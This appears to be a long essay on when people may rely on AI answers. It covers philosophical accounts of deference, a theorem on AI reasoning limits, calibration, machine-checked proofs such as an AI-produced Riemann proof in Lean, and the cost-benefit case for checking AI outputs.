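Lange rejects complete replacement of the user's judgement, because a system may lack information that the user has. The user may also come to see it as infallible and stop noticing mistakes. He argues that the system's output should be one reason among others. In his precise version, the user defers unless at least one of four conditions holds:

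- The question lies outside the domain where people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to the view he rejects than he suggests. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and their own reasons play no part in the answer. The difference is that the user has to keep looking for exceptions. The fourth condition is also hard to apply to an opaque system, because the user may not know what it considered. A doctor who knows the scanner was faulty that morning has a good reason to overrule the system, but one who merely has a different impression of the scan usually doesn't.

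Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, think a good record cannot by itself justify relying on a particular output. They require three further things, and none can make up for the lack of another. The system must make its limits clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. The user must be able to inspect and contest the basis of its answer. The system must also treat users and affected communities as credible sources of knowledge. For example, a medical chatbot should not dismiss a patient's account of their pain because it doesn't fit the usual description.

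In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write about AI agents that gather and produce knowledge with little human supervision. They base trust in these agents on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and good epistemic behaviour. They want institutions and technical systems around the agents, including records of where information came from. They also worry that human review of the agents' work could disappear, which would remove one way to discover that a record is no longer correct.

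The accounts disagree most clearly about a system that has an excellent record but cannot give reasons.

| Account | May a user rely on such a system? |
|---|---|
| Durán | Yes, if technical, scientific and social evidence shows it to be reliable |
| Lange | Yes, within its validated domain, unless one of the exceptions applies |
| Karnatak and colleagues | No, because the user cannot inspect or contest the basis of its answers |
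| Marchal and colleagues | Not on competence alone |

Karnatak and colleagues' standard seems too strict as a general rule, because it would forbid a user from relying on a very accurate system when the only alternative is a guess. They limit it to settings where AI shapes what people believe, such as legal or medical advice, where the ability to contest an answer is often worth demanding. But contesting an answer is a way of checking it, so their standard doesn't help someone who cannot check an answer. Their requirement that a system signal its limits is more useful to that person, because it could help them tell which answers the system's good record applies to. Lange's standard is easier to apply, though he thinks few current systems meet it. He thinks narrow tools, such as well-tested systems for medical images, come closest.

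### A system that is right or says "I don't know"

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) define trustworthiness much more strictly in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They call an AI trustworthy if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "I don't know". By this definition, the balloon thermometer is not trustworthy, and neither is any human expert who is occasionally wrong.

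Their theorem concerns AI systems that reason consistently, meaning they answer a question correctly whatever its wording. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The question is how long to use each treatment to minimize the total time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the two rates are equal, any division of the dose takes the same time.

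Comparing two rates is easy when they are ordinary fractions. But a question can also specify a rate by giving a program that calculates it to any accuracy. Suppose two such programs have each produced 0.50000 so far. The rates may be equal, or they may differ at the millionth digit. An AI that always answers has to stop calculating at some point and commit to an answer.

Someone who has the AI's code can exploit this by writing programs for the two rates that run a copy of the AI on the same question. The programs produce 0.50000… until the copy answers. If the answer uses the first treatment at all, they make the second rate slightly higher from then on, so the only right answer is to use the second treatment alone. If the answer uses only the second treatment, they make the first rate higher. The AI's answer is wrong either way, and more computing time or memory doesn't help.

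The theorem has five parts:

1. If each problem has only one permitted wording, some AI answers all of them correctly.
2. An AI that always answers and accepts every equivalent wording will be wrong infinitely often.
3. Detecting these errors is strictly harder than solving the problems. Even a checker that makes random choices cannot have a better than 50% chance of being right on every input.
4. For some questions that an AI answers correctly, no AI can give a logically correct explanation.
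5. There is an AI that accepts every wording and a time limit, and then either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or says "I don't know".

The AI in the fifth part could compare the two rates digit by digit until they differ. If they differ at the sixth digit, it can identify which treatment to use. If they still agree when time runs out, it gives up. With enough time it solves every problem that has a single answer, but it never recognises a tie. Giving up is unavoidable because no program can work out in advance which questions it will eventually solve.

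The third part is less intuitive. Knowing one right answer is not always enough to spot a wrong one, because some questions have several right answers. If someone asks for a prime number, a checker that has only 7 as a known right answer cannot reject 11 just because it is different. The 50% limit comes from an argument that removes the randomness. If a checker were right more than half the time on every input in some collection, one could work through its possible coin tosses until more than half of them had led to the same verdict, which would then be certain to be right.

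### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to certain problems, though these include many common kinds of optimization. It also assumes that the AI accepts questions of any length. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a system with human-level intelligence would have to accept them, since a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of an arbitrarily long number. In practice, neither people nor computers can handle questions of unlimited length, because people have limited time and computers have limited memory.

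The theorem also has a version for finite systems, which constructs questions only slightly longer than the AI's own program. In the programming language MATLAB, the extra length is at most 3,300 characters for the first such question. Large language models accept inputs far shorter than the files that store them, so these questions would not fit. The construction needs only the part of the program that handles arithmetic, but that part is hard to separate from the rest of a language model. Such models may well fail on shorter questions too, but the theorem doesn't show how often.

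The errors in the treatment example can also be harmless. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.5000001, using the wrong treatment adds less than a millionth of a second. The durations are badly wrong, but a patient who cares only about the total time wouldn't notice. A user who can accept a nearly optimal answer has an easier problem than the one in the theorem.

The definition is still useful for answers that come with certificates. A model paired with a sound checker meets Bastounis and colleagues' standard exactly if it gives an answer when the certificate passes and says "I don't know" otherwise. Without such a checker, a system can rarely guarantee that it is never wrong, so the user needs to know how often it is wrong.

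### Using confidence to decide which answers to accept

An AI system can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is averaged over the questions people ask, so a few questions designed to defeat the system hardly affect it unless people ask them often. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers, which is true of a guarantee for every possible question but doesn't rule out calibration.

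Suppose a calibrated system answers 1,000 questions, 600 with 99% confidence and 400 with 60% confidence. It gets about 594 of the first group and 240 of the second right. A user who accepts only the first group and treats the rest as "I don't know" will have about six wrong answers instead of 166, but will also lose about 240 right ones. This system still makes errors, unlike Bastounis and colleagues' ideal system, but the user can choose how many to risk.

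To help people choose between these answers, a system has to be calibrated and also give higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. A system that gave every one of them with 83.4% confidence would be calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which to rely on.

In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) try to estimate whether a single answer is correct when nobody knows the right one. They train a tool to recognise, from a small model's internal activity, when that model's next word or word fragment is likely to match the choice of a larger "expert" model. They combine the tool's scores with the small model's own probabilities into 15 indicators that they use to predict whether the whole answer is correct. They need the larger model only during preparation.

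The tests covered short programs, mathematics problems and multiple-choice medical questions. The new scores helped most with the programs and the medical questions, while the results for mathematics were mixed. Predictors trained on one subject sometimes worked on another, but the reverse was not always true. A confidence score therefore needs a track record with the same model and the same kind of question. The method may also miss errors that the small model shares with the larger one, because an answer typical of an expert can still be wrong.

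## Whether a verified answer must also be understood

A sound check can leave people with no idea why an answer is right. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) gives a small example. Anyone can confirm that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. Another method is to write the numbers in a row and write them again underneath in reverse order, so that each of the 100 columns adds up to 101. The two rows together total 10,100, so one row totals 5,050. Both methods establish the answer, but only the second shows why it is right. Someone who has seen the second method can also work out in a few seconds that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500,500.

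Philosophers disagree about what it means to understand a proof. An article in Boston Review mentions two accounts, one based on reconstructing the plan behind the proof and the other on having the abilities needed to reason successfully. On either account, nobody seems to have understood the whole 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it came out. Alpöge wrote that he intended to do his best "to understand and impart understanding" of the argument.

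### The four-colour theorem

The modern dispute began with the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite list of cases and had a computer check them, which nobody could have done by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out a conflict between three claims. A proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem. Yet mathematicians accept the theorem as proved. Tymoczko gave up the first claim and concluded that mathematicians had changed their idea of proof to admit a kind of experiment, since their belief in the theorem depended on evidence that a machine had worked properly.

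Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so the computer had only given them a new way to check. A proof can also be impossible to survey even when no computer was used. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. No referee read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one case stayed open until 2004, when two of them settled it in a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

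In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argued that people can know a theorem through a computer without their knowledge becoming empirical. Someone on page 30 of a proof relies on remembering that they checked the lemma on page 5, but "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of the proof. Memory only preserves a justification the person already had. Burge thinks other people's statements can preserve justification too, and that we are entitled to accept a statement we understand and that someone presents as true, unless we have reason to doubt it. He extends this to computers because they are made by rational people and can carry the results of reasoning. A reader needs eyesight to read the screen, but eyesight only gives access to the result.

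The entitlement lapses when there is reason for doubt, so it applies more clearly to some machines than others. Language models make so many mistakes that nobody should accept one's unsupported claim to have proved something. Lean's kernel has a much better record, but the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture is a reason for some doubt, and people responded by fixing the bug and running other kernels. Their response provides evidence about how machines perform, so knowledge of the theorem seems to have an empirical element after all, as Tymoczko argued. This hardly matters to someone who only has to decide whether to rely on the theorem, because the risk of error is the same whether or not their knowledge counts as empirical.

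### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), argued that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem because colleagues read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, not because of formal logic. Few theorems get this attention. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes their remark that "only a tiny fraction" of the theorems published each year come to be understood and believed by any sizable group. A proof that a program works is even less likely to get such attention, because it is long and dull, and the program will soon change. A small change to a program can also alter its behaviour completely, so an old proof may establish little about the new version.

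If De Millo and colleagues were right, 17 million lines of machine-written Lean should inspire little confidence. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proof is social but deny that formal verification conflicts with this. The Riemann proof supports their view. Dozens of people helped check it, and a much shorter version appeared within days. Fukui thinks De Millo and colleagues were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. Much of that process now concerns the statement and the checker instead of the steps of the proof.

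The older social process sometimes amounted to trust in the people involved. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, tends to believe that Appel and Haken's proof is correct, though he has no first-hand knowledge of it. He knows Appel's son, who told him about helping with the programming, and he admires Haken for taking credit for only the "last 20 percent" of the work. These are reasons to think that Appel and Haken were honest and careful, but they are much weaker evidence about the computation than the formal version Georges Gonthier had completed four years earlier, which the kernel of the Coq proof assistant checked.

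### Thurston's answer

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston attributed the four-colour dispute to people's wish to understand a proof as well as to know that its conclusion holds. He thought doubt had little to do with it. He says mathematicians usually want understanding, not a collection of answers. Mathematics advances when people find better ways of thinking, so counting theorems is a poor measure of progress.

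*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof in 1990, mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made the actual proof important.

Thurston was also defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned against speculative mathematics and used one of his results as an example, calling it "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". Jaffe and Quinn replied to his essay in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, describing him as a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be careful about judging what other people need from his own experience.

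They had a point, since one person's understanding is of limited use to others without a proof they can check. Bessis takes Thurston's side in *The fall of the theorem economy*, but his own story illustrates the problem. He says the proof of what he calls his best theorem felt obvious to him, but he never wrote it down. He announced the theorem only as an informal remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk. Anyone who wanted to use it would have to take his word or prove it themselves.

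### Is the Lean code a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede apply similar ideas to the Riemann hypothesis. They argue that a proof lets people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle each reader can check it alone. Historically, proofs could do this because people could understand and share them, so De Toffoli and Duede hold that both qualities have been necessary for a proof to justify belief. The magazine's introduction to the article adds that a proof must provide insight, and says that the AI proofs have done none of these things.

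De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The standard explanation is that such proofs still work because someone could, in principle, expand each one into a formal proof. On that explanation, the Lean code should be the best kind of proof. They suggest instead that the large number of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to look for a different ideal.

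Their argument is weakest where it assumes that anyone who can't follow a proof has to take somebody's word for it. A mathematician with enough memory and processors can run a kernel on the Riemann proof. She then depends on an instrument, as an astronomer depends on a telescope, but not on the word of whoever produced the proof. Most people will rely on reports from those who ran the kernel, but mathematicians also rely on one another for results outside their own fields, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

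One person working alone could check every step of the shorter version of the proof in a few months without ever seeing why the argument works. If that isn't enough to justify believing the result, the person must be missing insight. But justified belief doesn't always require insight, since adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one justifies the belief that they total 5,050.

The strongest reply to De Toffoli and Duede needs only three premises: the formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the kernel accepted a proof of it, and the kernel does not accept proofs of false statements. If these hold, the theorem is true, and someone with good evidence for them knows that it is. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad holds that "a formal derivation suffices to justify the informal claim" (quoted in Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value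 of Mathematical Proof*). Fukui, a psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider to mathematics, similarly separates the kernel's check from the later work of understanding why the theorem is true.

People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a quick test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. The new proof shows that the hypothesis is true, and a programmer can use the test without knowing how the proof works.

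Weatherall and Wolfson object that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have "epistemic value", meaning it can do everything mathematicians need proofs to do. They discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment in which an oracle can say whether any given mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would end mathematics, because people invent its methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics.

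This is mostly compatible with the reply to De Toffoli and Duede, because Weatherall and Wolfson say that justification is not their main concern. A proof can justify belief in a theorem and still fail to give mathematicians what they were looking for. Weatherall and Wolfson also cite a 2022 paper by John Burgess and De Toffoli, which argues that many disputes about formal and informal proof are only about terminology. The dispute over whether to call the Lean code a "proof" seems to be partly of this kind.

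The code also differs from Rav's oracle in that it contains the whole argument, so people can try to extract the ideas. Alpöge's note already names one source, Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements. The guide doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so it explains the structure of the argument but can't yet replace the code.

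### Correct proofs that teach little

Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that experienced mathematicians judge a proof by its "smell" before they check the details. A good proof has a recognisable strategy, and readers can tell which steps are new, which are routine and which overcome the main difficulty. An AI trained only to be formally correct could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight. In 2024, the AI system AlphaProof solved olympiad problems with formal proofs that were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

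A clear strategy that resembles others that have worked is also evidence that a proof is right. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but someone can probably repair the mistake if the strategy is clear and familiar. This evidence matters most when nobody checks every line, and less when there is a formal check. AI has also made it less dependable. Klowden and Tao note that AI-written mathematics can look flawless while containing elementary mistakes, such as treating all odd numbers as prime.

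Even a short and easily checked result can be hard to understand. In July 2026 someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with an AI model. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture implies that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place. Anyone who knows the algebra can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and then finding where the map sends two particular points, and can follow every step. Yet *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Terence Tao thought the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote an explanation of it.

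A proof's length is only part of the problem. The Jacobian counterexample is surveyable in Tymoczko's sense, and De Toffoli and Duede's readers could check it on their own. But checking it doesn't show how anyone could have thought of it.

### How people digested the unit-distance result

The counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is a good contrast, because people had read and simplified it before it was widely known. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 20 May. A shortened proof appeared the same day in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. That paper has nine authors, although Kallel and El Louadi count five. The nine had more than a day to work on the proof, since OpenAI had shown it to them in advance and they consulted one of their references on 9 May.

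The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Erdős found that rescaling the grid gives more. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, such as the one 1 step across and 8 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 points at distance 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so the count per point keeps growing as the grid grows, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of unit distances would be less than n¹⁺ᵋ for all large enough n.

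OpenAI's model replaced the whole-number coordinates with numbers from richer systems called number fields. In his part of the paper, Will Sawin explains why people had probably missed this. The natural approach is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it, but every field then gives the same growth rate that Erdős found, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. The model instead kept the size of the numbers fixed and used larger and larger fields.

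After reading the proof, Sawin also found a simpler version. The original proof controlled how a collection of prime numbers behaves in each field, while Sawin's version needs only one prime, such as 101. With the authors' sample values, this gives about n¹⁺ᵋ unit distances with ε around 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This ε is extremely small but enough to refute the conjecture. A later construction of the same general kind raised ε to 0.014.

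Sawin then examined whether the method would work on the related problem of how few different distances n points can have, and found a serious obstacle. A prime that contributes a large factor to the unit-distance count would contribute very little here. A prime ideal of size 101, for example, would improve the result by a factor of only 1 + 1/101, or about 1%, while the loss to overcome is about as large as before. This shows other mathematicians, or AI systems, where the difficulty lies, though it doesn't prove that the method must fail.

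All this was much easier because the proof was short. Victor Wang, another author, notes that the complete argument takes only a few pages for someone who has taken a graduate course in number theory, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a later formal check in Lean, which runs to 14,831 lines and assumes two results from earlier papers. Its authors compared the statements of both results with the original sources by hand.

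The digest also helped mathematicians judge how much they had learned, which doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof. Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" on whether the result has improved their understanding of discrete geometry. The result shows that number theory has more to contribute than they had suspected, but it doesn't introduce powerful new geometric tools.

### What understanding adds to reliability

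Understanding a proof can reveal that its statement is wrong. For example, someone who checks only the formal statement might overlook the mistake in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that refers to some exponent instead of every exponent. But anyone following the proof would see that it deals only with fourth powers and wonder why it omits the other exponents. This extra check matters most when a statement relies on new definitions. It added little for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement was already in Lean's library.

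Trying to understand a proof can also expose a fault in the checker. Gopinathan made the bug behind the false Collatz disproof easy to see by shortening the argument. If people had been satisfied with the kernels' result, the bug could have lasted longer. Extra kernels offer similar protection and are much faster, but a person trying to find the proof's main idea looks for a different kind of fault.

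Someone who uses a verified theorem exactly as stated gains little from understanding its proof. Understanding helps more when they want to extend the theorem to a case it doesn't cover. For example, a theorem about smooth surfaces doesn't apply to a surface with one sharp edge. An engineer who understands the proof may be able to judge whether the edge matters, or whether a small change to the argument would deal with it. That judgement is a guess until somebody proves it, but it helps the engineer decide what to try.

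Bessis makes a related complaint about large machine-written proofs. Mathlib organises its definitions and results so that people can reuse them. He contrasts this with an AI-written formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing results, which is about 200,000 lines long and, he says, has no intelligible interface. People can still use the final theorem, but the intermediate results are hard to use if nobody knows what they are for.

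All these benefits depend on real understanding, and people often think they understand an argument that turns out to be wrong. Fukui recounts how Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was false. The error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. Fukui had a similar experience when he tried to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof and suggested checking it in Lean. Formalizing the last step improved Fukui's understanding, because he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he then saw that he had never proved it.

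On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. These reports alone don't show that the proof fails. But by the next day, the evidence of correctness was much stronger for the machine-written proof, which nobody fully understood, than for Masullo's, which was written for people to read.

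### Understanding for its own sake

If formal checks became perfect, understanding would add nothing to confidence in a theorem, but mathematicians might still want it. In *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, Oded Goldreich separates a proof's power to convince people from the understanding it provides. He argues that helping people understand theorems is an aim in itself, and that it's a mistake to regard mathematicians as machines for producing proofs.

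Measuring error rates cannot settle whether he is right, because the question is about what mathematics is for. Someone who wants a prime-number test may not care why the Riemann hypothesis is true, while a number theorist who has spent twenty years on it probably does, and neither is mistaken about the evidence.

This kind of value may get less attention. According to Chuma and colleagues, Tao has observed that people who get results by prompting an AI often can't answer questions or give talks about them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. Park proposes that institutes pay people to reconstruct and simplify major machine-made proofs, producing explanations rather than new theorems.

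The lack of understanding may also be temporary. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The first, about an equation for fluids without friction, already had a readable proof. The second, about fluids with friction, had a clear strategy but still needed a properly written proof. The third, on the Riemann hypothesis, was the least digested. All three had formal proofs in Lean, so the ranking concerned only how much work remained for readers. Tao expected digesting the third to take some time, but thought having a human author to talk to would help.

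### Predictions that an experiment can confirm

Scientists often accept a result without understanding how someone thought of it. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, which is how a person arrives at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, which is the evidence for it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Duede uses this distinction to argue that an opaque model can lead scientists to well-supported results. If they use the model only to find ideas to investigate, they can justify the conclusion by other means.

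In 2020, for example, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which molecules stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. It picked out the antibiotic candidate halicin, which other researchers had studied as a possible treatment for diabetes. Laboratory tests then showed that halicin kills several dangerous bacteria. Anyone who doubts the network can repeat those tests, so the network's opacity doesn't weaken the evidence that halicin works in the laboratory.

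Duede's earlier argument is consistent with his criticism of the Riemann proof. Claude's search for the proof is part of discovery, so its opacity is harmless for the same reason as the neural network's. The Lean code, which he and De Toffoli find unintelligible, is supposed to provide the justification. But a laboratory test can be convincing even if nobody knows how the drug kills the bacteria, as long as people understand how the test works. A kernel's check seems similar, because people can understand how the kernel works and why it should reject false proofs without following the particular proof it accepted.

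An experiment justifies only the predictions that somebody tests. Suppose a model ranks 100,000 compounds, and chemists test the top 100 and find 40 that work. The tests give good evidence about those 40, but none about the 99,900 untested compounds. If the chemists discard the rest, they are relying on the model's ranking alone, and its opacity matters again. If they tested 100 of the rejected compounds at random and none worked, the 95% upper bound on the share of rejected compounds that work would be about 3%, so the model could still have missed nearly 3,000 useful compounds.

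## How much checking to require before relying on an answer

Chemists may be right to discard 99,900 compounds on a model's advice, because testing them all could cost more than the useful ones are worth. Most people who use AI answers face a similar tradeoff on a smaller scale. Checking an answer takes time or money, but acting on a wrong one may lead to a larger loss.

### When a check is worth its cost

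A check pays for itself if it prevents losses greater than its cost. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the check detects, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and K the cost of the check. On average, checking is worthwhile if

e × d × L > K

Suppose an AI system tells a business owner that a planned change will not trigger a tax. A wrong answer would cost the owner $10,000. An accountant charges $200 to check the answer and catches 90% of such mistakes. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check saves an average of $450 (0.05 × 0.9 × $10,000), which is $250 more than the fee. If the chance is 1%, the check saves an average of only $90 and isn't worth the fee.

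The owner breaks even on hiring the accountant when the chance of error is about 2.2%, and may find it easier to judge whether the real chance is above or below that figure than to estimate it exactly. Even a system that has made no errors on 100 similar questions could be wrong about 3% of the time, which is often enough to make the accountant worth hiring.

A cheaper check can be better even if it misses more mistakes. Suppose checking a tax website takes $20 of the owner's time and reveals 60% of mistakes. With a 5% chance of a $10,000 mistake, the check saves $300 on average, for a net gain of $280, compared with $250 from using the accountant alone. The chance of error is then about 2%, so adding the accountant would save at most about $180 for $200. If a mistake would cost $50,000 instead, the accountant would save up to $900, and the owner should use both. The accountant's added savings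 assume that he or she catches 90% of the mistakes the website missed, which is optimistic because those are probably harder to catch.

Checks also raise false alarms. If the accountant rejects 10% of correct answers, and each rejection makes the owner abandon a change worth $1,000, the false alarms cost about $95 per check on average. The check is still worth paying for, but its average net benefit falls from $250 to $155.

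The formula resembles one that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for deciding whether someone had been careless. He considered people negligent if they skipped a precaution that cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Hand included harm to other people, which a business owner might leave out when working out the value of checking an answer.

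### What the formula leaves out

**Irreversible harm.** On average, a 1% chance of losing $1 million costs the same as a certain loss of $10,000. An insurer with thousands of customers can rely on that average, but it doesn't help a family that would lose its home. Later savings also can't compensate a patient who has lost a healthy kidney because a system misread a scan. Making the action reversible sometimes takes less work than checking the answer. If an AI agent identifies 10,000 files as duplicates, moving them to an archive for a month protects the owner better than inspecting a few before deleting them all.

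**Losses that fall on others.** Suppose a wrong answer would cause a $10,000 loss, with a clinic bearing $1,000 and the patient the rest. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a $200 check that catches 90% of errors reduces the clinic's expected loss by only $45, so a clinic that considers only its own costs will skip it. The patient would want the check but may not know that the clinic has a choice. Laws and professional rules exist partly to deal with this problem.

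**Repeated errors.** If a bank uses one system for 10,000 decisions a year, with a 1% error rate and a $10,000 loss per error, it loses $1 million a year. A $200 check still isn't worthwhile for any single decision. But suppose half of the errors come from one fault that staff could repair after seeing an example. Checking 500 randomly chosen decisions would cost $100,000 and have about a 90% chance of finding such an error, and the repair would save $500,000 a year. The formula doesn't include this benefit because it applies to one answer at a time.

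People who gain from an AI's mistakes can make those mistakes more likely. If a company checks AI-approved invoices only above $1,000, a fraudster can submit false ones for $990. The AI's error rate on honest invoices is also a poor guide to its error rate on invoices written to fool it. Randomly checking invoices of every size helps, because a fraudster can't predict which ones will be checked.

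These gaps lead to a dispute that no cost estimate can settle, about whether anyone still needs to be able to review a system's individual answers if it has a good record.

### The case for demonstrated accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI systems by their demonstrated accuracy, even if nobody can explain their answers. Doctors already accept many drugs on this basis. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London argued that evidence that a treatment works is often more reliable than the theory of why it works.

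Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning. It took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

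London adds that a doctor's own judgement is opaque too, since colleagues often can't tell which features of a case influenced it. Choosing a system because it is easier to understand can therefore reduce accuracy without making decisions more transparent than doctors' decisions usually are. If an opaque system misses 5 tumours in 100 and a simpler one misses 8, a hospital needs a benefit from the simpler system large enough to justify missing three more tumours per 100.

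London would let hospitals use a system only for the exact task on which researchers have validated it, and only after trials that compare it with current care and measure results that matter to patients. On this view, the mistake would be to use the pneumonia model to decide who needs care, a use nobody had tested.

Few systems seem to meet these conditions. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, had links to registered prospective trials, and three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, and software that only measures an organ on a scan may not need one. But FDA clearance alone doesn't provide the evidence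 London requires.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give another reason not to insist on explanations. Suppose a second program reports that an opaque classifier judged a mole by its size, shape and colour. A doctor then needs a reason to believe that report, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. They conclude that a system's reliability can justify believing its result but does not by itself justify acting on it. For example, a system may correctly identify the treatment that offers the longest life expectancy, but the patient may prefer one with fewer side effects.

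### The case for reviewing each answer

By contrast, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that black-box algorithms should have no place in highly sensitive practices such as medicine, as Durán and Jongsma report. Karnatak and colleagues don't exclude such systems, but a list of citations wouldn't meet their requirement that users can inspect and contest each output. Users have to be able to see which evidence supports which claim, find out why the system selected that evidence, and correct the output if it is wrong.

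The best argument for this position is that a track record describes past cases, while the user has to decide about the current one. Karnatak and colleagues draw on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant is competent and gives people a detectable sign of it. A system that is right 99% of the time but sounds just as confident when it is wrong gives no such sign. Reviewing the answer may provide one, especially if the reviewer has information the system lacked.

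Review also protects people who never chose to rely on the system. A patient can accept a drug's failure rate in return for its benefits, but someone who loses a job or goes to prison because of an AI's answer usually hasn't agreed to that risk. Knowing that the system is right about most other people is little comfort to them.

The requirement can do harm, though, when the reviewer can't tell right answers from wrong ones. People often accept wrong answers that come with a convincing explanation, so a hospital may only appear to be getting a second opinion. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system and often overrules it makes the results worse. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

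### Raising the standard with the stakes

A third position is that the standard should vary with the risk. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with a possible framework for assessing their risk. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the framework rates software by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Expected risk rises with both, so software that suggests a leaflet about hay fever would need less evidence than software that orders chemotherapy.

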